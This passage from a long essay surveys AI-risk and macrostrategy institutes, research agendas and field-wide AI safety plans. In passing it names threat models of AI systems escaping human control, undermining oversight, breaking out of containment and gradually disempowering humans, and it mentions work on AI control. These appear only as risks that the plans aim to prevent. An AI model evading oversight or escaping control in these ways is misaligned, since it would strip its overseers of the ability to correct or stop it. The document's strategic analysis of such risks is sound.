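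Former staff also blamed FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there before helping to set up CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt ran its Research Scholars Programme, a two-year training programme for young researchers. When he resigned in 2021, he wrote to Bostrom that the institute had suffered because Bostrom put his own research before relations with the university. Sandberg admits that FHI paid too little attention to university politics and handled its growth badly.

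Nearly all the detailed accounts come from people who worked at FHI, so the faculty's side is missing. But several of them criticise their own institute, which makes it fairly credible that poor management contributed to its closure. FHI had donors and applicants until the end, so lack of interest in its research does not seem to have been the problem. Being part of a university did restrict what it could do, however. In 2020 Jan Kulveit led a project at FHI that forecast the spread of COVID-19, and he wanted to extend it to warn the whole world about a possible second wave. A philanthropist offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers.

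### Comparing causes and comparing risks

#### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened at Oxford in 2018 to study how people can do the most good. It was based in the same faculty as FHI but worked more like an ordinary academic department. Its founding director was the philosopher Hilary Greaves, whom Vivalt credits in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* with creating a community of academic philosophers and economists interested in these questions.

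The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) wanted academics elsewhere to work on its questions alongside its own staff. It kept its economics and psychology teams small and relied on outside researchers for most of the work in those subjects. According to its own account of its history, GPI held 20 academic workshops, and young economists from its training programme went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT.

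Some of its research challenged the case for working on existential risk. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the GPI philosopher David Thorstad considered a simple model in which humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every century. If each century that humanity survives is worth v, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect four more centuries, and halving the risk for this century alone raises that to 4.5. With a risk of 1% per century, halving this century's risk raises the expected future from 99 centuries to 99.5. The gain is half a century in both cases, and even eliminating this century's risk adds only one century, however long the expected future is.

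This looks like the kind of crucial consideration FHI was searching for, and it supports the opposite conclusion from Bostrom's astronomical waste argument. Bostrom's argument is strongest if humanity will be much safer once it gets through the next century or so, while in Thorstad's simple model humanity never gets safer. A donor deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction would have to judge which assumption is more likely.

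GPI closed at the end of July 2025, and its own history does not explain why. Ough had contrasted it with FHI, describing GPI as a comparable institute that was less eccentric, was easier for academics to understand, and had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. GPI could hire people while FHI could not, which suggests that the faculty objected to FHI in particular. But GPI outlasted FHI by only 15 months, so its example no longer shows that a more conventional institute is safe at a university.

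#### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) as an independent think tank in 2011. Their main project was the most direct attempt by any of these institutes to answer a cross-field question. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, they proposed a single study of every global catastrophic risk, combining numerical risk analysis with qualitative reasoning. According to CSER's talk announcement, *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, the project aimed to find the total risk and which parts of it were most worrying. Baum also wanted it to identify the best ways to reduce the risk, as he explained in a 2015 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

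Studying the risks together matters because an action that reduces one can increase another. Nuclear power, for example, may slow climate change but may also help more states build nuclear weapons. GCRI calls these risk-risk trade-offs, and a specialist in one risk may easily miss them.

Such a study could also help funders decide which risk to spend on next, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose humanity faces three independent risks this century, with a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI, 4% from pandemics and 1% from nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.99, or about 85.5%. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point would raise this by 0.95 points. Cutting the nuclear risk by one point, which would eliminate it, would raise it by 0.86 points. Since the two gains are nearly equal, the best place for the next grant depends mainly on how much each point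 costs to remove, and the largest risk may still be the cheapest to reduce.

An integrated assessment would need estimates for every risk and every way of reducing it, and these are hard to find. Lifland and Siegmann gave very different answers for a single AI scenario. Baum and Barrett presented their paper as a concept with some initial work. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute describes the assessment as the framework for its other research, and the institute says it has compared risks for several particular decisions. These narrower studies may be more useful than an estimate of the total risk to civilisation, which a policymaker with a specific choice to make does not need.

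At least one important funder was interested early on. GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013) records a discussion of work that cuts across risks and who was doing it. Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, was one of the interviewers. It is unclear whether the conversation affected any grants. Baum was still running GCRI in May 2025, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), more than a year after FHI closed.

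### Convergence Analysis and its critics

In 2019, Convergence Analysis justified its existence by arguing that strategy research was the most valuable kind of work on existential risk. The argument led to a discussion on the EA Forum about whether researchers can do strategy at all.

The most detailed criticism came from Max Daniel, the commenter who challenged the authors to prove him wrong with results. He knew this kind of work from helping to run FHI's Research Scholars Programme and, before that, what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. He said he was mostly stating his views rather than arguing for them. He had thought about the post for one minute, and about the wider question for between one and a thousand hours, depending on how one counted.

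Daniel's doubts were mainly about strategy research that did not draw on data or practical detail. He thought effective altruists had mostly exhausted this kind of research for existential risk. If more of it were still very valuable, he argued, the money spent on it at FHI and elsewhere should have produced more specific results in the previous five years. He accepted that it had produced some useful insights, such as that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. But he thought the remaining questions were either extremely hard or required close knowledge of a particular setting, including organisations' private information.

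He was reluctant to call work that reduced strategic uncertainty "research", because he expected it to look more like executives debating their company's strategy than like Newton working out his theory of mechanics. He was keen on work that would immediately help Open Philanthropy divide up its money, but pessimistic about outsiders considering in the abstract how to allocate resources between risks.

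Daniel preferred to look for useful information that would be easy to collect. For instance, somebody could interview US officials about how well they understood AI, or gather better data on funding for AI research. He thought he could list 10 to 100 questions that he would pay significant sums to have answered reliably.

David Kristoffersson, a co-author, agreed that strategy research with no data or practical detail would not be useful. But he thought a modest amount would be enough to support valuable work, and that deciding which information to collect was itself a strategic question. He pointed out that the basic ideas of existential-risk reduction had come from what he would call research, and he wanted more of it, though he thought it would have to be different in some important way. He hoped to meet Daniel's challenge to produce results within a few years, but warned that foundational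 research could take time to prove useful.

Siebe Rozendal, another author, replied to the comparison with executives. He thought the best company strategies drew on a lot of research by employees and consultants, and that the executives' discussions raised new questions for researchers. He said he was about to spend a summer at CSER studying almost exactly the question that Daniel thought outsiders should avoid.

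The history of AI governance supports both sides. FHI decided to work on it because of a broad argument that technical safety would not be enough, the kind of insight Kristoffersson wanted more of. It did so only two years before Daniel wrote his comment, which counts against his claim that recent results were scarce. But much of what the governance researchers did next required detailed knowledge, such as Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI capabilities, which corrected several common misconceptions.

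Daniel's scepticism has held up well on how to divide money between risks. GCRI's proposal shows how difficult the question is, and an outsider cannot find out what each organisation could do with more money or staff. A funder is better placed to ask, but teams that compare risks are not secure inside a funder either. Open Philanthropy had a team that compared global catastrophic risks, and outsiders have heard that it disbanded or restructured the team in mid-2025.

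Convergence later turned to AI, including the question of what a theory of victory for AI governance should contain. In 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 11 organisations where readers might find macrostrategy work, and Convergence was not among them. The list is advice for job-seekers, so a group may be missing for many reasons, but Convergence's absence gives some sense of how far this work has shifted to other organisations since 2019.

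### Who does this work in 2026

The 80,000 Hours estimate of dozens of AI macrostrategy researchers is a guess, not based on a published count. If "dozens" means between 24 and 100 people, they would equal roughly 2% to 9% of the 2025 AI safety workforce. FHI alone had about 40 staff at its peak, although many worked on biosecurity, technical AI safety or other specialised subjects.

80,000 Hours calls Forethought the clearest current example of an organisation devoted to AI macrostrategy. Forethought's report *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* argues that people need to prepare now for many neglected problems besides misaligned AI. The organisation has also published a series on what a truly good future with advanced AI would look like and how to make one more likely.

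The AI Futures Project released an updated version of the model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025 and is also working on a positive vision for advanced AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which starts from an ethical view that gives special weight to suffering, does macrostrategy under an agenda called "strategic readiness". Rethink Priorities, which surveyed the AI governance field in 2022, has set up a new AI strategy team. The team had not published anything when 80,000 Hours wrote its review.

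The other organisations mostly do macrostrategy alongside other work. Redwood Research, for instance, works mainly on controlling and aligning AI systems, but one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, has also written about which broad strategies against misaligned AI would make sense at different levels of political will. This is closer to field-level strategy than most of the research on the list, because it addresses what people should do as circumstances change. ACS Research studies "gradual disempowerment", in which humans slowly lose influence to AI without a sudden takeover.

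Several of the 11 organisations also give grants, including Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Future of Life Institute. A researcher at one of these can ask a colleague which projects need money and may see the private information that Daniel thought strategists needed. FHI's researchers had to persuade outside funders to pay. But a grantmaker's staff may concentrate on the options their employer can fund and be slower to conclude that its grants contribute to the problem.

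80,000 Hours recommends this career path to people who would be good at it, but also discusses reasons against it. One is that people might do better to deal with urgent dangers now and leave speculative questions until more evidence and better AI tools are available. It replies that nobody knows which dangers will be most urgent or how long the opportunity to act on each will last. AI tools may also improve unevenly and become good at strategy only after the important decisions have been made. These points justify having some people work on strategy now, but they don't show whether there should be dozens or hundreds.

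### Who acted on the research

These institutes affected what other people worked on, but the evidence is much better for some cases than for others. It is clearest for AI governance, where FHI hired researchers, published early research and spun out a whole team as GovAI. Some of today's work on AI governance therefore traces directly back to FHI. Many think tanks and governments have since taken up the subject for their own reasons, so FHI is not responsible for the whole field.

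*Superintelligence* reached the largest audience. Bill Gates and Elon Musk publicly praised it, and Musk became a donor to FHI. Sam Altman wrote that it was the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI, and in December 2015 he co-founded OpenAI. The book may have made him more careful about safety, but readers could also conclude from it that whoever builds superintelligence first will be enormously powerful. Whether the book reduced the risk depends on how these effects balance, and nobody knows what its readers would have done without it.

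80,000 Hours credits macrostrategy research with putting the welfare of AI systems on Anthropic's agenda, and names Bostrom and Carl Shulman as pioneers of the idea. It also thinks this research helped widen the range of AI risks people work on. These claims are plausible, though 80,000 Hours has an interest in making a career in macrostrategy look worthwhile and gives few details about how the ideas spread.

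Governments also consulted FHI's staff. Toby Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General on existential risk after writing *The Precipice*, and contributed to the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*. In 2021 FHI co-wrote a report on how the United Kingdom could prepare for extreme risks, which a British minister mentioned favourably in a speech. According to 80,000 Hours, a major UN report to which Ord contributed called for AI regulation and new international institutions, in keeping with his research. Other contributors may have wanted the same things, so the similarity does not show that Ord influenced the proposals.

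Influence is also a poor measure of whether the advice was right. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted imminent worldwide famine. Several governments acted on the fear of overpopulation, which turned out to be greatly exaggerated. Many Indian states required people to be sterilised to obtain water, electricity or ration cards. An institute that persuades governments to act on a speculative risk could do similar harm if it is wrong, and might not find out for decades.

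None of these institutes assigned work to another organisation. GPI tried to interest academics in its questions, and GCRI offered analysis to decision-makers. FHI had the most influence over who did what, because it could choose its own staff, renew their contracts and start new teams, but it gave its teams wide autonomy and held very few planning meetings. One former employee moved to another organisation partly because its strategy was more coherent than FHI's.

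## Research agendas as a way to direct a field

An institute that can't give orders to other organisations can still publish a research agenda, a list of questions it would like them to answer. A doctoral student may find a thesis topic in it, and a funder can compare applications against it. Researchers can also use it to see which questions nobody has tried to answer. None of them has to accept the institute's authority or meet the people who wrote the agenda.

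### Disentanglement research

In 2017 Carrick Flynn argued that AI strategy was stuck because its questions were huge, vague and often dependent on one another. He handled recruitment for FHI and managed its AI strategy programme, but was writing in a personal capacity. People needed to know, for instance, how to slow an arms race in AI and how openly to publish AI research. An economist or lawyer who wanted to help had no obvious place to start.

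Flynn called the missing work "disentanglement research", which breaks up a problem like this into questions that other researchers can answer with more ordinary methods. He expected clearer questions to lead to answers, then to policy recommendations, and finally to work for the many people who could put those recommendations into practice. He advised most people to build skills and look for positions of influence until then, because early mistakes in policy are hard to reverse. He thought people could safely recommend only three or four things to governments, such as funding safety research and avoiding arms races.

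All this depended on skill at disentanglement research, which he considered rare. He had tried it without success, and thought the only good sign of talent was having already done it well, as Nick Bostrom had. That was little help to newcomers. One commenter wanted three examples and a list of open questions before deciding whether to try it, and another suggested a short essay test anyone could take.

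A commenter with experience of the medical establishment doubted the whole approach. The commenter thought that if ten clever effective altruists theorised about that establishment from outside, somebody with years of experience could refute them in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments and companies that are also complicated, so aspiring strategists might learn more by working inside them. Another commenter, who claimed inside knowledge of policymaking, warned that if AI strategists waited for certainty, other people would write less careful policy without them. The European Union passed its AI Act while people in the field still disagreed about basic strategy.

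### Making a vague question usable

FHI's own agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), appeared the next year. It divided the field into three clusters of questions and compared them to aspects of building a new city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel, which limit what anyone can build. AI politics is like the conflicts between developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance is like the master plan that all of them might accept if they could cooperate.

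His discussion of arms races is a good example of disentangling. "How can countries avoid a race to build advanced AI?" is too broad for one researcher, so Dafoe listed six conditions that would make an agreement more likely:

- Both sides see a lot to gain from it, or a lot to lose without it.
- They already trust each other to some extent.
- They agree on what compliance would mean.
- Each can easily check that the other is complying.
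- Neither would suffer much if the other cheated.
- Neither has much reason to cheat.

Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other subjects of negotiation on the last four, but that new technology might help to check compliance and limit the damage from cheating. An engineer can work on ways to check compliance without knowing anything about diplomacy. Dafoe also described four kinds of international body that could oversee an agreement. The weakest would only set safety standards, and the strongest would control the dangerous technology itself.

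Later researchers made the question about checking more precise. Barnett and Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) how governments could monitor the computing power they already know about, especially to make sure nobody uses it to break an agreed halt to AI development. Their colleague Robi Rahman is leading a project for SPAR, a mentoring programme, on what besides verification might persuade distrustful countries to cooperate. There is no evidence that these researchers took the question from Dafoe, but it is now specific enough for a single project to address.

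### Five agendas compared

In "Crucial questions for longtermists" (2020), Convergence Analysis tried to cover almost everything that matters to people who prioritise the long-term future. The topics include AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons, climate change, totalitarianism and recovery from the collapse of civilisation. Under each, the researchers broke large questions into smaller ones and linked to relevant reading. They looked particularly for questions that would explain why people with similar goals prefer different strategies.

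Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* for AI researchers who already had some interest in the risk of extinction. They described 29 directions for technical research and sorted them by the number of people and AI systems involved. Twelve concern one person or group delegating tasks to one system, and the last four concern many people delegating to many systems.

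*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. A committee that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell drafted it from existing agendas, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants then commented over several rounds, and the writers tried to keep to points of broad agreement. After a second meeting, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues updated it in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

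| Agenda | Scope | Ranking of questions | Assignment or funding | Signs of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | AI governance | None, on purpose | None, though his own group worked on many of the topics | Research by his own group |
| Convergence Analysis | Most existential risks | None | None | One follow-up post and an expert's comment |
| Critch and Krueger | Technical AI research | None | None | Hard to trace |
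| Barnett and Scher | AI governance, mainly how to halt dangerous development | Stars on about 40% of projects | Paid fellowship | At least one closely related study |
| Singapore Consensus | Technical AI safety | Three urgent areas added in 2026 | None | A second meeting and a new edition |

The Global Priorities Institute's workshops and training gave academics a reason to work on its questions, which a published list might not have done.

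#### Leaving the choice to researchers

Dafoe deliberately gave no advice about which work should come first. He was willing to advise individuals, but thought the community needed a vast range of work and that people should specialise in what they were good at. His simplest rule was that people should start with the questions that interested them most.

Research agendas suit a movement in which nobody assigns tasks, but they leave to chance which questions get studied. Suppose 29 researchers each pick one of Critch and Krueger's 29 directions independently and at random. The chance that nobody picks a given direction is (28/29)²⁹, or about 36%, so around ten directions would get no one. Real researchers would probably leave even more empty, because many would choose the same fashionable subjects. A shared list of who is working on what could prevent duplicated work, and it would also help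 a lot to fill the gaps if some researchers were willing to take the remaining questions. Barnett and Scher offer a simpler version by inviting researchers to contact them if coordination would be useful.

Barnett and Scher also do more than the others to sort their questions, which number about 400. Separate labels mark questions that people inside the US government or AI companies are best placed to answer, questions that are still too vague to be projects, and questions that nobody can yet make progress on. They also star about 20 main questions, which come to roughly 160 projects when sub-questions are included. They expected their team to make progress on only a small subset of the full list.

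Flynn had worried about a shortage of usable questions. By 2025, this list alone had about two questions for each of the roughly 200 researchers Jason Green-Lowe counted in American AI governance. Many were still one or two steps from being well-defined projects, so much of the disentangling remained to be done. But someone with a year available could now find plenty to work on, and needed more help choosing among the questions.

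The 2026 Singapore Consensus offers some help in setting priorities. It describes three areas as critical because of recent developments: the growing misuse of AI, the safety of powerful models that anyone can download, and AI systems that can undermine human oversight. But it then lists several research priorities for each of seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, so a government with money for five projects would still have to choose among dozens.

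### From a question to a study

One of Barnett and Scher's starred questions is about trends in the computing power needed for inference, which means running an AI model after its training. This matters for regulation because some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If developers can make a smaller model much more capable by letting it run for longer on each task, those rules may not cover some dangerous systems.

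*Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) offered researchers $1,200 a week for eight weeks. Fellows would spend the first week choosing a project from the team's list or designing one related to its agenda, and the rest working on it under the team's guidance. In August 2026 the team published a fellowship project, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which examines trends in inference and how they might affect AI governance.

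The team doesn't say that the fellow took the topic from the agenda, and many people were interested in inference by then. If the agenda did lead to the study, it did so with a lot of support, because the organisation that asked the question also recruited, paid and supervised the researcher. That support may not continue, since MIRI says in *Recommendations for People Getting into Technical AI Governance Research* (2026) that it has no plans for another fellowship in the near future, and offers newcomers reading lists and advice.

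One question on Convergence Analysis's list was how small the human population could become before it lacked the genetic diversity to survive. An unpaid outside reader with a background in population biology replied that genetics was probably not the most important factor. The reader imagined 10,000 survivors in about 100 scattered groups, and suggested asking more generally what size of population humanity could recover from. This was a small success, since a comment is much less than a study, but the reader improved the question as well as responding to it.

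Dafoe's influence is harder to measure. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe (2018) described more than ten pieces of research from a group with five full-time researchers. His agenda already cites several of them, including a survey of AI experts and a report on malicious uses of AI. So the agenda partly described projects already under way, and a match between its questions and the group's output doesn't show that it directed anyone. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* claims that the organisation has "helped define and shape the field" since publishing that first agenda. GovAI also trained people who went on to governments and AI companies, which may have shaped the field more than the agenda did.

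Another difficulty, which Critch and Krueger pointed out themselves, is that researchers would probably pursue many of their 29 directions for reasons unrelated to existential safety. For example, thousands of people would have worked on making AI systems easier to understand even if ARCHES had never been written.

Funders can make researchers more likely to follow an agenda by paying for work on its questions. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists the philanthropic funder's questions for the year and accompanies a call for proposals. Applicants may reword a question if their project clearly serves the same scientific aim. The Singapore writers could only hope to inform research funding, though the donor Jaan Tallinn was one of the contributors in 2026.

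### Different ideas of the catastrophe

People with different ideas of how a catastrophe would happen are unlikely to agree on which questions come first. Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophic risk from AI. Barnett and Scher also listed four, and three are roughly the same: war between great powers, AI systems that escape human control, and lasting authoritarian rule. Dafoe's other source was a slow loss of values, as competition forces everyone to give up what they care about in order to keep up. Barnett and Scher's was misuse, for instance by terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Someone worried about terrorists might start with the security of AI models, which would do little about the slow loss of values.

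Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute are jointly trying to find out how far such differences go across the field. According to their *Solving the Right Problem*, the field lacks a consolidated overview of how people have modelled existential risks from AI. A threat model, in their sense, describes the causes and steps that could lead to an existential catastrophe. They argue that without an overview, researchers and policymakers may be relying on different threat models, or on ones they have never examined. This makes it harder to coordinate research, policy advice and public communication.

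Their systematic review is the first of several planned papers. The team has collected documents from academic databases and the AI Alignment Forum, and is asking experts to suggest any it has missed, including blog posts and book chapters. In later stages, it plans to identify gaps and disagreements and work towards a consensus among researchers.

The review would give future agendas a common set of dangers to refer to. But it leaves out documents that discuss only remedies and take a threat model for granted, and unexamined assumptions may be most common in those documents. Even if people agreed completely on the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, they could still disagree about which are most likely or which would take the fewest resources to prevent.

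### What agendas leave out

Authors know more about some questions than others. Dafoe warned that his agenda went beyond his expertise and that he might have given some topics less detail than they deserved, so he asked specialists to write short reviews of neglected topics. The Singapore Consensus avoided part of this problem by excluding policy research, but in 2026 its writers acknowledged that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. On sexual abuse material, they thought the science was fairly mature and the main obstacle was getting people to adopt common standards, which more research would do little to change.

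Agendas also rarely tell anyone what to stop doing. Critch and Krueger discussed how each of their 29 directions might do harm, but kept all of them because excluding every direction with a possible downside would have left almost nothing. Barnett and Scher described four possible futures for AI governance and called three of them "reckless and dangerous". They still listed research questions for all four, to make the bad ones somewhat safer if they happened. The 2026 Singapore Consensus made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a fourth main area and kept the original three. A document that needs broad support from more than 100 experts is unlikely to describe some of their work as not worth doing.

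Few agendas connect one field with another. The Singapore Consensus recommends screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone who gets dangerous instructions from an AI model would still struggle to obtain the materials. Much of that work falls to biosecurity organisations, which have their own priorities. Convergence Analysis asked cross-field questions, such as how much priority AI should get and how far climate change increases other existential risks. It left these questions open, and no funder had agreed to act on the answers.

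An agenda can be useful even if only some of its questions are answered. A good method for monitoring chips, for example, still helps if nobody works out the trend in inference costs. The steps of a plan depend on each other much more. Barnett and Scher's preferred future begins with an "Off Switch", their name for the technology, laws and institutions that would let the world stop dangerous AI development when it decided to. This would require both an agreement and monitoring to enforce it, since neither would achieve much alone. Their agenda comes closer to a plan than the others do because it sets a goal and gives reasons for it. But it consists mostly of questions about how to build the Off Switch, and they wrote that the world still needed "detailed plans that might actually work".

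People can also use an agenda without sharing its authors' goal. A government that opposes a halt may still want to monitor chips for national security. The Singapore meetings could bring together people from competing companies and from both China and the United States because participants only had to agree on what was worth studying, whereas a plan would have required them to decide which of them should slow down.

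## Plans written for a whole field

A plan has to specify more than a research agenda does. BlueDot's *What makes a good AI safety plan* defines a plan as a set of proposed actions that answers "who does what, when, how and why?" The "why" covers both how an action contributes to the wider goal and why the person or organisation would want to take it. BlueDot considers most existing plans pretty bad. Some assume that everyone will cooperate, some amount to little more than "solve alignment somehow", and some ignore the hardest parts.

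Five questions help to compare plans for AI safety. Does the plan state an end point? Would following its steps lead to that end point? Does it name who should act? Has anyone adopted it? Does anyone keep it up to date?

### Looking for the agreed plan

Brandon Riggs came to AI safety from business, where he had worked on entrepreneurship and strategy. In 2024 he went to an EA conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, hoping to learn the field's overall plan. He spoke to about 30 people who worked on AI and found no consensus on what the plan was. Many did impressive work without thinking much about where it fitted in. He came away with the same impression after several months among researchers at the London Initiative for Safe AI. In mid-2025 he published an EA Forum post calling for a single high-level plan that everyone could see.

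For the post, Riggs looked through nine organisations and projects, most of them from an online map of the field, and a few well-known articles. He asked whether AI would be safe if a group completely finished its work. If Redwood Research found a way to control even a hostile superintelligent system, somebody would still have to make every developer use it, which is the deployment problem again. If the United States and China agreed to stop racing, somebody would have to enforce the agreement and deal with other countries. Convergence Analysis did have a high-level strategy, but he thought the world could achieve all four of its intended outcomes (better alignment, governance, funding and coordination) and still not be safe.

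This is weak evidence, as Riggs acknowledged. He called his notes very quick, expected the founders of these groups to object to them, and warned that he might have seen what he wanted to see. A conference and a shared workplace are not a representative sample of the field, and he said he could have missed an existing plan. But even if a few insiders have a plan, it does not coordinate the work of a newcomer who spends months looking for one and can't find it.

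Riggs also drafted a plan to show what he meant. In it, people would solve four problems (misaligned AI, misuse, runaway superintelligence and accidents) and find a way to enforce the solutions everywhere. He said he had slapped it together and that it involved a lot of "magic wand waving". He suggested that the work would be finished when the risk of extinction from AI was 1 in 14 million per century, a number he took from the odds of a fatal crash on an airline flight. Toby Ord estimates the risk at about 1 in 10, so the field would have to halve it about 20 times. Nobody could measure such a small chance of something that has never happened, so it is a poor signal for when to stop. Riggs also didn't assign the steps to anyone.

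The EA Forum post *The Missing Piece* made a similar call for a "grand strategy", which it defined as a set of strategies that specifies what each member of a coalition should do in every situation it may face. Taken literally, this would be a huge document. Ten organisations facing just five yes-or-no uncertainties, such as whether China will sign a treaty, would need 320 instructions to cover the 32 possible situations. The writers hoped that software could help by extracting causal claims from the AI safety literature and showing where people disagree. They were seeking funding for a year of full-time research.

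### Plans to prevent superintelligence

Riggs thought *The Compendium* came closest to what he wanted. It explains the extinction risk from AI and takes its plan from *A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published in 2024. He would have been happy for the community to adopt it as a first version.

*A Narrow Path* is a plan for policymakers by four writers, divided into three phases. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and set up institutions that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The conditions for this phase include bans on AI systems that improve other AI systems and on systems that could break out of the environment containing them, as well as a limit that keeps general ability below superhuman level. In Phase 1, international institutions stop these measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states or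 secret development by a rogue group. Phase 2, called "Flourishing", begins once the world is stable enough to pursue the benefits of AI safely.

The plan's end point and actors are clear, so most of the criticism concerns the steps. Riggs asked how anyone would enforce the ban on AI systems developing AI, since the plan included "auditing and monitoring activities" without describing them. Another critic thought the safety conditions would be costly and unpopular. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) reviewed the plan's six policies during a short exercise organised around it, and found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on what AI systems may be able to do, and too few incentives for states to sign the treaty. This was one participant's review, so it counts for less than a detailed assessment by arms control specialists.

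Enforcement matters so much because the ban has to last. If there is an independent 5% chance each year that somebody gets round it, the chance that it holds for 20 years is 36% (0.95²⁰). For a 90% chance of holding that long, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.5%.

#### ControlAI's campaign

The campaign group ControlAI turned the book's principles into the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), in which its staff inform lawmakers and the public about superintelligence and ask them to support a ban. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* says a good plan should address the whole problem, be public, make good use of extra people and money, and work through democratic institutions.

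ControlAI uses these tests to criticise other groups. It objects, for example, that METR designs evaluations for dangerous behaviour in AI models, but a company could ignore the results and carry on. It also calls Open Philanthropy's approach undemocratic because it relied on placing trusted people in AI companies and governments. ControlAI competes with these groups for support, and METR could fairly reply that a field needs organisations that do one part of the job well. The whole-problem test is therefore better suited to a plan for a field than to one organisation's plan.

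The DIP passes its own test partly because ControlAI describes success as a ban on superintelligence enforced by an international agreement, which by definition would solve the problem. The uncertain step is getting from informed lawmakers to an enforced ban, especially in the United States and China. ControlAI depends on those governments to act, just as METR depends on somebody to act on a test result, though ControlAI does specify what they should do.

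#### Disagreement about the end point

Many people in AI safety would reject a ban as the goal. The physicist Max Tegmark has divided the community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely, usually because they think somebody will build it anyway, and people who do not want to race at all. The LessWrong post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* called this division counterproductive, but plans for the two camps would contain opposite instructions for some organisations.

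Convergence Analysis left the disagreement open. Its paper *AI governance needs a theory of victory* offers three candidate accounts of success for debate. Riggs would have preferred to pick the best one and improve it. Debating three accounts is reasonable for researchers, but it doesn't settle which one an organisation should base its hiring on.

Karnofsky has questioned whether the field needs a plan in this sense. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he discussed four kinds of intervention, including standards and monitoring, information security, and AI projects that are successful and careful. He noted that many people thought the odds were so bad that only something more like a "plan" offered any hope. Part of this dispute is about how high the risk is. Someone who thinks humanity will probably be fine can be satisfied with several measures that each reduce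 the danger a little, while someone who expects a catastrophe by default needs a complete plan for preventing it, which would fail if any step were missing.

### BlueDot's hundred hours

In January 2025, a BlueDot staff member spent more than 100 hours thinking about AI safety strategy. BlueDot later published the notes, which describe 11 methods for making a plan. The notes are useful because they record what went wrong, which people who publish plans rarely do.

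#### From five risks to 125 steps

BlueDot began by listing the main risks and describing several scenarios for how each could happen. It then broke each scenario into a chain of steps and looked for ways to block each step. In its bioterrorism example, a radicalised person gets access to a capable AI system, learns from it how to make a weapon, obtains the materials, makes a pathogen and releases it, and the pathogen spreads. A developer could interrupt this chain by training the system to refuse such requests, and suppliers could do so by reporting suspicious orders.

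BlueDot's analysis grew quickly, from about 5 risks to about 25 scenarios, about 125 steps and potentially thousands of interventions. The list of risks was hard to compile because most published lists seemed incomplete or poorly defined. Language models could write a passable first draft of the analysis, but BlueDot struggled to get good interventions from them.

Even a complete analysis of this kind would not have shown what to prioritise. Suppose each of the six steps in the bioterrorism chain has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has. The whole chain then has a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶), and halving the chance of any single step halves the total to 0.8%, so the chain gives no reason to work on one step rather than another. A planner would also have to know what each of hundreds or thousands of interventions costs and how much it would change the odds.

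BlueDot found that interventions could also conflict. Restricting who can download powerful models may prevent misuse but works against spreading the benefits of AI widely. Other interventions operated at different speeds or required incompatible institutions. A list of 1,000 interventions contains 499,500 pairs that might conflict.

Chains were also a poor model for some risks. In a gradual loss of human control, many institutions weaken at once, including those that should correct the others, though any one of them failing alone might do little harm. BlueDot could not find obvious points to intervene in this case. The method kept producing small, separate fixes, which tended to add up to muddling through and doing generally good things.

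#### Working backwards from success

BlueDot made more progress by starting from success and asking what would have to happen on the way. It proposed five milestones:

- It becomes technically possible to control or align very powerful AI.
- Developers deploy only systems that meet this standard.
- Nobody uses those systems to dominate everyone else.
- Most people keep meaningful economic power as AI automates their work.
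- Humanity enjoys the resulting abundance and uses AI to solve its remaining problems.

There are only five milestones, so different groups could each take charge of one. This is the clearest proposal for dividing the work in any of these plans. The milestones overlap, though, because somebody might seize power with AI while developers are still negotiating over deployment. All five also have to succeed. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones are complete, the chance of completing them all is 33% (0.8⁵).

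BlueDot looked for work that would help with several milestones and listed buying time, spreading good ideas, training people, building political relationships, and making sure society learns from small mistakes before it makes catastrophic ones. These are sensible, but most AI safety organisations could already claim to do at least one of them, so the list would persuade few to change course.

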